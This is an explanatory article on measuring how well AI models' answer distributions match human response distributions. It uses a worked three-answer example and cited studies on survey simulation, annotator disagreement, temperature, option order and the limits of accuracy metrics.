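# Accuracy, KL divergence, total variation distance and win rates for comparing AI models with human response distributions

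## What is being compared and what the four measures ask

People often give different answers to the same question, and the shares who gave each answer form a distribution. Some questions have no correct answer, so this distribution is the best available reference for evaluating an AI model. Researchers mostly compare models with it using four kinds of measure: accuracy, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, total variation distance and win rates. Each reduces the comparison to one number, and different measures can rank the same models in different orders.

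AI researchers have traditionally relied on benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, usually with an answer key. When the questions concern language, humour or morals, the makers of the key often ask several people and keep the majority's answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked nine such keys against the answers of 117 people, using 30 questions from each benchmark. On average, people's answers agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about supportive language, the figure was 45%, worse than guessing. Its key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average, and their ratings varied widely.

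Some of this is probably error in the answer keys, and some is real disagreement among people. Ying and colleagues also picked benchmarks on subjective questions, so their figure does not apply to tests of arithmetic. The researchers leave out tasks such as theorem proving and protein structure prediction, where a correct answer exists and copying human mistakes would do harm.

### Three uses for a distribution of human answers

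The first use is simulating survey respondents. Good surveys are expensive, and a language model can estimate what share of a population would pick each answer. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey-makers use such estimates to pretest questionnaires, to fill in data for groups with too few respondents, and sometimes to replace surveying people. The paper tested sixteen models on 961 older survey questions and 250 new poll questions. The best model's estimates were about as accurate as a poll of 23 random people on the older questions and 49 on the new ones.

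*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) gives an example of models misjudging how people's answers are distributed. Huang and Lee took 340 respondents from the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 70% of these people agreed or strongly agreed, 26% chose the neutral middle option and 4% disagreed. Huang and Lee then gave three language models each respondent's age, sex, education, income, party and religion, and had the models predict that person's answer. GPT-5.4-mini predicted no neutral answers, Gemini 3 Flash predicted them for 1% of respondents and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%. The models also erred in different directions. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree.

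Economists also care about the spread of answers because differences between households affect how the whole economy behaves. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks households what they would do after an unexpected 10% change in future earnings. The survey offers seven answers, including "Spend some and save some". If every household in a simulated economy picks the most common answer, the simulation lacks the variation that economists want to study.

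The second use is labelling. Much AI training and testing depends on annotators, people who label texts, images or videos, and annotators disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) recounts that researchers traditionally treated this disagreement as noise. Even when a dataset keeps every annotator's label, as GoEmotions does for its 58,000 Reddit comments, most work has used only the combined label.

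In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) studied the disagreement that a combined label hides. In natural language inference, an annotator reads a short context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from existing test sets, including some items from a related task with two choices. Two of the items had the same original vote, three to two for "definitely correct", but got quite different results from the new annotators. The first context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between "definitely correct" and "neither". The second describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones,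 and the statement is that she is listening to music. For that item, 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither".

Not every label needs this treatment. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) used 300 TikTok posts that the platform had removed around a German state election. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators largely agreed on whether a post was political (0.81), but agreed much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48). They therefore scored models against the majority label on the first question and against the distribution of annotators' answers on the second. The second question is probably harder and more consequential for a content moderator.

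The third use is for models that developers want to reflect the spread of opinion in a population. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this distributional pluralism, meaning that the model is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a hypothetical question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access, the model should give those answers in the same proportions. For real opinions, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists two benchmarks built from surveys, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, as widely used.

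Whether a chatbot should behave this way is debatable. Sorensen and colleagues note that a model that matches a population will often express that population's common opinions, including harmful ones, and that nobody has settled which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. An answer that sets out all the reasonable views may help someone asking for advice more than a single view drawn at random in proportion to its popularity. The case for matching proportions is strongest when the model has to stand in for a population, which makes this use similar to the first.

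### P, Q and the terms that describe them

The human response distribution, P, is the share of people in a stated population who give each possible answer to a question. The model distribution, Q, is the probability a model gives to each of the same answers. Researchers obtain Q in different ways. Huang and Lee counted the answers of 340 simulated respondents. Bang and colleagues mostly asked the models to state percentages. Saxena and colleagues tested, among others, "decision models", which return a probability for every option on a list instead of writing text.

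P always describes a particular group of people. A national average and the figure for one age group can come from the same survey, but a model that fits one may not fit the other. Wu and Bodhwani treat the two as different targets.

One objection to comparing P with Q at all is that their spreads have different sources. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT play a set of economic games, 30 times in each role, and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people. They point out that the human spread comes from differences between people, whereas the chatbot's comes from one system answering repeatedly. A single person who played 30 times might look just as narrow, so a narrow Q is weak evidence that a chatbot is unlike *a* person. The objection is much weaker when the model stands in for many people, because it then needs to reproduce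 their spread. Wadley, in the University of Michigan's account of the study, gives product design, policymaking and education as areas where the chatbot's narrowness would be a limitation.

Matching P is also a separate task from predicting individuals. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on annotator disagreement that scored the two separately. In one example, Steve says "hi" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. One task was to predict the resulting distribution, which is 0.5 on rating 1 and 0.25 each on ratings 2 and 3. The other was to predict each annotator's rating. A model can do well on the first task and still fail the second. With the vaccine answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, it could reproduce the shares of 70%, 26% and 4% exactly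 and be wrong about six people in ten, by attaching the answers to the wrong respondents.

Three more terms describe a single distribution. The mode is its most common answer. The support is the set of answers that have a probability above zero; in the vaccine example, "neutral" lies in the support of P and outside the support of GPT-5.4-mini's Q. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

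H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

The sum runs over all answers x, and an answer with zero probability adds nothing. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when all answers are equally common. With three answers, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The parachute item, at 50 to 50, has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the headphones item, at 93 to 7, has 0.25.

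Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which answer has which share. If a model swapped the shares of the most and least common answers, its entropy would not change.

### The worked item

Readers can check every measure by hand using an invented question with three possible answers, A, B and C. Of the people who answered it, 55% chose A, 30% chose B and 15% chose C. Four invented models answer the same question.

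| | A | B | C | Mode | Support | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (P) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | A | A, B, C | 0.97 |
| Mode-only model | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | A | 0 |
| Tail-dropping model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | A | A, B | 0.67 |
| Order-swapping model | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | B | A, B, C | 1.01 |
| Uniform model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | three-way tie | A, B, C | 1.10 |

The mode-only model gives the most common human answer every time. Real systems sometimes come close to this. In the game where a player divides a sum of money with a stranger, Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 offered an equal split in every session. The tail-dropping model gives the two common answers in the right order and in roughly the right proportions but never gives the rare one, much as the vaccine models lost their neutral respondents.

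The order-swapping model has a different fault, which is that it puts B slightly ahead of A. Its spread is close to the human one, and its share for C is exactly right. The uniform model gives every answer the same probability, so it contains no information about the question and is a useful baseline for the others.

### Four measures, four questions

Accuracy usually measures whether the model's top answer matches the most common human answer. KL divergence measures how badly the model's distribution predicts the answers people give. Total variation distance is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other answers to match the human distribution. A win rate is how often the model's output beats another output.

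That last description is loose because "win rate" names two different quantities. The Turing-test win rate, which Saxena and colleagues take from Mei and colleagues, is the chance that a model's answer is more common among humans than a randomly chosen person's answer. It is calculated from P and Q, without judges. The preference win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which judges prefer one system's output to another's, and it does not use P. The two can easily give different results, since people may prefer an answer that few of them would have given.

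The name "Turing test" adds to the confusion. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) defines win rate as the proportion of the time that an interrogator, faced with an AI system and a person, took the AI for the human. This version again uses judges, but they decide who is human rather than which output they prefer.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about a model. The mode-only model gets a perfect accuracy score because its top answer is the human mode. It also wins or ties every Turing-test comparison, because no answer is more common than A. Saxena and colleagues say this is why some models seem to "beat" humans at being human-like. But nearly half the people in the worked item gave an answer that this model never gives, and both KL divergence and total variation distance penalise it for that.

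Reversals in the other direction occur with real models. Nie and colleagues tested nine language models on three sets of items. On two of the sets, the least accurate model, a small one called DistilBERT, had the best KL divergence of the nine. On one of those two sets, a baseline that gave every label equal probability had an even better KL divergence.

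## Collecting the human answers and obtaining the model's distribution

All of these measures start from P and Q, so an error in either one affects the score. P comes from a survey or a group of annotators. The same model can produce a very different Q depending on how researchers question it.

### The human answers

P needs a stated population, an exact question and a date, because opinions change. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used a Pew Research Center survey from September 2019 in *Emulate or Estimate?* to test models whose training text ran to 2024 or 2025. They say it is unclear whether such models reproduce the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

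The model should get the same question wording as the respondents did, because wording can change both people's and models' answers, and not necessarily in the same way. People tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, so "Is the weather good?" can get different answers from "Is the weather good or bad?" (an example from Braun, 2025, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*). Braun found that putting questions into a yes/no format also changed models' answers significantly, in English, German and Polish. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested models on reworded and reordered survey questions. According to Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, the nine models in that study did not reliably show the effects that such changes have on people.

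Surveys rarely reach every group in proportion to its size, so pollsters give each respondent a weight. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used such weights to build OpinionQA from 15 Pew polls, which typically had thousands of respondents each. The weighted share for an answer x is

P(x) = Σ w_h · 1[h chose x]

The sum runs over respondents h, the weights w_h add up to 1, and the bracket equals 1 if that person chose x and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 people answered the worked item, but only 50 of them were under 40, although under-40s make up half the population. If 20 of the younger people and 105 of the older people chose A, A's unweighted share is 62.5%. Counting each age group as half of the total gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70% = 55%, the figure in the worked item. Hou and Wang point out that an unweighted comparison only describes the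 people who responded. Weights only correct for characteristics that the pollster measured.

Researchers must also decide how to handle refusals and "don't know" answers. If 20% of people answered "don't know" to the worked item and researchers dropped them, the shares of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 would describe only the other 80%. With "don't know" as a fourth answer, the shares would be 0.44, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.20. Either choice is defensible if Q follows the same rule. Grief-Albert and colleagues dropped refusals and rescaled the remaining shares. Santurkar and colleagues also left refusals out of both distributions, but they compared the refusal rates of people and models separately, which keeps more of the information.

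Annotation projects usually have far fewer people per item than surveys do. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) used three datasets of possibly offensive or abusive texts. One had six annotators per text, one had five, and the third mostly had two or three. With five annotators, every share is a multiple of 20%. If five randomly chosen people answered the worked item, there would be a 44% chance (0.85⁵) that none of them chose C, which would leave C outside the support of P.

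Small groups also agree by luck more often. Two random people would give the same answer to the worked item 41.5% of the time, but five would all agree only 5% of the time. In Pavlovic and Poesio's data, annotators agreed fully on 86% of items in the dataset with two or three annotators and on 42% in the dataset with five. The texts also differ, so the number of annotators probably explains only part of this gap. Annotators are often not a random sample of any population, and then P describes those annotators, not the public.

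### Three ways to obtain Q

One method calculates Q from the model's token probabilities. Before writing each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers show the model the question with the options labelled A, B and C, end the prompt with "Answer:", and look up the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and "C". Other tokens, such as "I" or "The", also have some probability, so the researchers divide each label's probability by the sum of the three. If the labels had probabilities of 0.33, 0.18 and 0.09, dividing by their sum of 0.60 would give 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15.

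This measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with each label. That may not match the answer it would write out in full, especially if it tends to start with words such as "My answer is". The probabilities are never zero, but the researcher may not see all of them. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so a rare option can be missing from the list. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing option the leftover probability or the smallest listed probability, whichever was lower.

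The second method is to ask the question many times and count how often the model gives each answer under particular settings. If the model replies with only a label, the share of each answer approaches its token probability as the number of draws grows, but this may not hold if the model writes an explanation first. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that reasoning before answering narrowed the distribution of answers, apparently because the model commits to one justification.

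An answer that never appears in the sample gets an estimated probability of exactly zero. Suppose a perfect model has true probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 on the worked item. The chance that ten draws contain no C is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 30 draws, it falls below 1%. For an answer with a true probability of 5%, the chance of missing it in ten draws is 60%. If C is missed, the ten draws might be six As and four Bs, which gives a Q of (0.60, 0.40, 0) and makes KL(P||Q) infinite. This Q is the same as the tail-dropping model's, so such a sample can't distinguish a model that never answers C from one that answers C as often as people do.

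The third method is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. This measures the model's estimate of other people's answers, which may differ from its own answers to the question. The distribution contains an exact zero if the model writes "0%" for an option, and if the prompt requires whole percentages, the model cannot express half a percent.

Sampling a model's answers and having it state probabilities can give very different results. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama-3.3-70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, with 300 airports to choose from. In 300 separate draws at a low-randomness setting, it chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At a higher setting, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the rest. When it stated probabilities instead, it gave about 35 airports a probability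 above zero. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show which method is closer to people.

### Testing the methods against human answers

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) ran that comparison in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, beginning with a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. Although the model had all the information it needed, its token probabilities were badly off. It came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in one reply or stated the probability.

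They then had five models predict how particular groups, such as Democrats or women, answer subjective questions. The test used 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from the cross-national GlobalOpinionQA, and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. Some prompts only named the group, while others also included the group's real answers to five similar questions. Each score below is the total variation distance between P and Q, averaged over questions, groups and both kinds of prompt, so lower is better.

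| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability scored 0.363. Token probabilities therefore did worse than this uniform baseline, partly because these models put nearly all their probability on one or two options. Always giving the most common human answer, as the mode-only model does, scored 0.712.

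Even 30 perfect draws from the human distribution would score 0.115 on average, so some of the error in the 30-answer scores comes from having only 30 answers. A model that writes all 30 in one reply can also take its earlier answers into account, which it can't do when asked 30 separate times. Separate draws would follow the token probabilities and would probably score much worse.

All five models did best when they stated percentages, but the results are still not very good. On OpinionQA and the book ratings, GPT-4 scored 0.204, and crowd workers who guessed the same groups' answers scored 0.250. As Meister and colleagues say, few people would base social science on participants guessing each other's opinions.

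Later studies mostly found the same ranking. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers with ten models and eight methods. The percentages that models stated consistently matched the answers of population subgroups well, while methods based on token probabilities often did worse. *SimBench* (2025) found the same for models trained to follow instructions.

Pavlovic and Poesio got the opposite result with GPT-3.5. They asked it about 101 texts from each of their three datasets and either drew ten answers per text or had it state a distribution. At the highest temperature setting, sampling had average total variation distances of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.22, against 0.36, 0.20 and 0.36 for stated distributions. Most of sampling's advantage came from texts on which all the annotators agreed. A method that tends to produce one answer does well on such texts, so the best method partly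 depends on how much people disagree. Some of the unanimous agreement is probably due to chance, because each text had only a few annotators.

### Correcting Q with human data

If a model's distributions are wrong in a consistent way, some human data can help correct them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested this on 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys. They obtained Q by asking the same question five times, asking five paraphrases of it, or having the model state a distribution.

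They then fitted a regression that predicts the human share for an option from the model's probability for it. Suppose the model gives four options 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the human shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.15. The regression is fitted on four pairs, one per option, the first being 0.6 and 0.25. For a new question, they applied the regression to each probability separately and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

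Kambhatla and colleagues used an alignment score based on Wasserstein-1 distance, where 100 means identical distributions. On questions that the regression had not seen, the averages for five leading models were as follows:

| Method | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same question five times | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Five paraphrases | 64.1 | 84.6 |
| Stated distribution | 80.1 | 85.1 |

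Across all models and settings, the average gain was 16.3 points, and one to ten human distributions were usually enough training data. The correction almost removed the differences between methods. With stated distributions, it raised average alignment with respondents in Central Africa from 69.7 to 81.1 but lowered alignment with those in Australia and New Zealand from 85.6 to 82.6.

It's not clear how much of the corrected Q still comes from the model. On the World Values Survey, nine of the fifteen combinations of model and method had the same score, 80.3, when the prompt named no group. This would be unlikely if the models' own predictions still mattered much, so the regression probably often returned about the same distribution whatever the model predicted. Testing the regression against a constant guess would settle this.

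### Base and post-trained models

Most of the models above are post-trained, meaning that after learning to predict text they were trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants. Base models are trained only to predict text. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions, for Americans in general and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants.

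To sample answers, they had each model reply 100 times in its own words, without seeing the options, and used another language model to assign each reply to an option. They also had each model state percentages. The average total variation distances were:

| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
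| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were clearly better when sampled, and post-trained models were better at stating percentages in two of the three pairs. Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. The poor results from sampling in earlier studies may therefore be due more to post-training than to language models in general.

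Assigning equal probability to every option scored 0.271, and the base models beat that in only 11 of 21 comparisons, so their advantage is smaller than it looks. The prompts also differed, with the base models continuing an interview and the post-trained models following an instruction to simulate a participant. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for stated percentages, 0.142, but Anthropic has not released its base version, so outsiders cannot check whether the pattern holds for such a model.

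### Temperature

Temperature is a setting, T, that controls how random a model's choices are. It changes a token's probability Q(x) to

Q_T(x) = Q(x)^(1/T) / Σ Q(y)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all options y. At T = 1 nothing changes. If a model matched the worked item perfectly at T = 1, its probabilities at T = 0.5 would be about 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05, and at T = 2 they would be 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23. As T approaches zero it becomes the mode-only model, and as T grows without limit it approaches the uniform model. One model can therefore look too certain or too varied depending on a setting that some papers don't report.

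Post-trained models are usually too certain, so raising the temperature often brings their answers closer to the human distribution. In Meister and colleagues' tests, adjusting the temperature cut the error of GPT-4's token probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, but only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama 3. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) tested a range of temperatures on questionnaire items, and the highest, 1.2, matched the human spread best in three of four set-ups.

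Sometimes a model's distribution has too little variety for sampling to bring out. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) prompted models for word associations. At every temperature tested, their answers were less varied than those of 100 people, and those of the largest model, Qwen, hardly varied even at T = 2. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) got nearly identical answers at T = 1 because almost all the probability was on one answer.

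Temperature also can't change the order of the answers, so the order-swapping model puts B ahead of A at every temperature. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested a small Llama model on OpinionQA and found an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22 from the human answers. The best single temperature reduced this to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance. Fine-tuning, or further training of the model, reached 0.13 on questions it had not trained on. Researchers who use human answers to choose a temperature should likewise use questions outside the test.

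### Option order

Models often favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 census questions to 43 models and found that they favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". Depending on the order of the two options in the question about sex, GPT-2 could seem to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

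The usual remedy is to ask the question with the options in every possible order and average the probabilities for each answer. Suppose a model ignores the worked item's content and always gives the label "A" 0.60, "B" 0.25 and "C" 0.15. In the original order, only 5% of its probability would have to move to match the human distribution. Averaged over all six orders, it gives each answer one third, just as the uniform model does. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that real models' answers also moved towards uniform after averaging, though instruction-tuned models kept more variation between questions.

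Many of those models are now old and some were tiny, but the problem persists. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, and its average answer moved by roughly 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such effects are generally modest in human surveys. *GYROval* (2026) recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and concludes that changing the order is the only workable remedy when a company's interface returns only text. The problem also depends on how Q is obtained. Ahnert and colleagues changed the order and labels of the options and measured how well a model's answers agreed across these versions, with 1 as perfect agreement. For their largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.60 with stated percentages.

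Order also affects people, however, so averaging over orders isn't always right. Hou and Wang point out that if the survey showed everyone the same order, averaging the model's answers over other orders makes Q measure something different from P. If the survey randomised the order, the model should get the same randomisation. Shuffling would break up a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all", so *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale for half of the draws instead.

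## Measuring accuracy when people disagree

Accuracy is the share of answers that a model gets right. When people disagree, researchers have to decide whose answer counts as right, and they use "accuracy" for three quantities: agreement with the most common answer, with a randomly chosen person, or with a particular person. On the worked item, a model whose distribution equals the human one scores 100% against the most common answer and 41.5% against a random person. To prevent this confusion, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) labels every table of results with the kind of answer that counts as correct.

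### Three quantities called accuracy

Majority accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's top answer is the human mode:

Majority accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[top answer of Q_i = mode of P_i]

The sum runs over the N questions, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. On the worked item, the mode-only and tail-dropping models score 1 and the order-swapping model scores 0. The uniform model has no single top answer, so its score depends on how researchers break ties. If they break ties at random, its average score is 1/3.

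The agreement rate is the chance that one answer drawn from the model equals the answer of one randomly chosen person:

Agreement rate = Σ P(x) Q(x)

Each product is the chance that both the person and the model give answer x. For the tail-dropping model, the sum is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.45.

Individual-level accuracy is the share of people whose own answer the model predicts:

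Individual-level accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[prediction for h = answer of h]

The sum runs over n respondents h. The model usually gets some details about each person, such as their age and education. If these details don't help at all, the expected score is the agreement rate. Otherwise, P and Q are not enough to calculate the expected score. As in the vaccine example, a model can get the shares exactly right and still assign the answers to the wrong people.

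### Why the most common answer scores best

A model gets the highest possible agreement rate by always giving the mode. To prove this, let m be the largest human share. No P(x) is larger than m, so

Σ P(x) Q(x) ≤ Σ m Q(x) = m

The last step holds because the model's probabilities add up to 1. The mode-only model scores exactly m. If there is only one mode, every other model scores lower, because it puts some probability on an answer with a share below m.

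| Who gives the answer | Agreement with a random person |
|---|---|
| Mode-only model | 0.55 |
| Tail-dropping model | 0.45 |
| Another random person | 0.415 |
| Order-swapping model | 0.3775 |
| Uniform model | 0.333 |

A model that matched the human distribution exactly would score 0.415, the same as another person. It would score lower than two models that never answer C. Its developer could raise the score to 0.47 by lowering the temperature to 0.5, but this would make its distribution less like the human one.

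The ceiling on this item is therefore 0.55. Inoshita expresses the same limit as a minimum error of 1 − m and averages it over all items in a dataset. For GoEmotions, with its labels grouped into seven classes, the estimated minimum error ranged from 0.258 to 0.391, so the best possible accuracy against a random annotator is between 61% and 74%. The estimate varied with the statistical method because each comment had only about three annotators. If a classifier appears to exceed the ceiling, Inoshita takes this as a warning that the ceiling is wrong, that test labels have leaked or that the two figures use different definitions of accuracy, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

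A model can exceed the agreement between two people much more easily. Two random people agree with probability Σ P(x)², which is lower than m unless all the answers that people give are equally common. But many researchers have treated agreement between annotators as the ceiling for a model. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this belief with a simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items "yes" or "no" with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, the model's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy for yes/no labels, was 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other.

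The model had no information that the annotators lacked. It did better because it always gave the more likely label, while they sometimes gave the less likely one. Suppose each annotator says "yes" to an item 70% of the time. They agree with each other 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always says "yes" agrees with each of them 70% of the time. A model can therefore beat humans on this measure just by being more consistent than they are. In further simulations, Richie and colleagues withheld some of the information that the annotators used, and the model did worse than the annotators when enough of it was missing.

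### What majority accuracy cannot see

Majority accuracy scores a 51/49 split and a 99/1 split the same way. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 49% and 51% on a question where people split 51/49. It is off by two percentage points on each answer but gets no credit, because it favors the minority answer. If the same model gives 51% and 49% on a question where people split 99/1, it is off by 48 points on each answer but gets full credit.

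A near tie also makes the mode hard to identify. If people split 51/49, a majority of five randomly chosen people will favour the less popular answer about 48% of the time. Many test sets have relied on groups of about this size.

In 2020, Nie and colleagues examined this problem with ChaosNLI, their dataset of 100 new labels per item. They took only contested items from SNLI and MNLI, two test sets for natural language inference. On these items, just three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. They also took every item from the development set of αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two explanations better connects two events.

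Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use it to detect careless annotators. They instead used easy items on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed. New annotators had to pass a test of five such items, and about one in ten of the items they labelled afterwards was a hidden check. Nie and colleagues blocked anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75%.

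| Test set | Items whose majority label changed | Majority accuracy, best model | Majority accuracy, second group of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 11% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 25% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| MNLI | 32% | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The changes on SNLI and MNLI are large partly because Nie and colleagues picked contested items. The changed items make up only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. For the last column, a separate group of annotators gave 100 labels to each of 200 items per set. On MNLI, two groups of 100 people favoured different answers on 14% of items, so a perfect score would depend partly on luck.

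Nie and colleagues then divided the items into groups of about equal size by the entropy of the human answers. As human agreement fell, the models' majority accuracy dropped from about 90% to about 50%. In the group with the least agreement, most models matched the majority answer on no more than 60% of items, and some did worse than a chance baseline.

The models were BERT, RoBERTa and others of that time, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But part of the drop would probably occur with any model, because the "correct" label in a near tie is close to a coin flip. In the parachute item, an extreme case, people split 50 to 50 between "definitely correct" and "neither". The dataset lists "definitely correct" as the majority label, so a model that answers "neither" is marked wrong. Nie and colleagues question whether improving scores on such items is useful.

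### Predicting a particular person's answer

Studies of simulated survey respondents often report individual-level accuracy. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Each model received a real person's demographic details and predicted that person's answer, either by choosing one option or by giving a probability for every option. When a model gave probabilities, the most probable option counted as its prediction.

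On the American questions, the best model was right 58.9% of the time. A lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with similar demographics did equally well, and a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the models scored between 17% and 28%, compared with about 39% for the lookup table. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the conclusion.

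The lookup table and the regression had the advantage of using thousands of real answers to the same questions. A researcher with a new question has no such data, so a model that does worse than these two methods may still be useful. But because the model did worse, 58.9% is not evidence that it can predict much about individuals.

Chen and colleagues also found that individual-level accuracy can miss large differences between distributions. On the American questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 58.7% of the time when it chose one option and 58.3% when it gave probabilities. But its overall distribution was much closer to the human one when it gave probabilities, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 instead of 0.090 (0 means the distributions are identical, and the maximum is 1). *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) also reports that higher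 accuracy does not guarantee a well-matched distribution.

Demographic details also limit individual-level accuracy. As *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out, a model can't distinguish between people with identical profiles. The best it can do is predict the most common answer for each profile. Suppose half of the population in the worked item is under 40, and this half splits 40%, 45% and 15% between A, B and C. The older half splits 70%, 15% and 15%, so the overall shares are still 55%, 30% and 15%. A model given everyone's age should predict B for younger people and A for older people, and it will be right 57.5% of the time. Without ages, it could reach 55% by predicting A for everyone.

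Real profiles may add even less. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave fourteen decision models eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, including age, position and sector. The models gave probabilities for each person's answers to 68 questions about work. On a score that gives credit for near misses, every model predicted these answers less well than the answer shares of other respondents did. A regression on the same eleven facts improved on those shares by only 1.0%, so the facts contained little information about how a person would answer.

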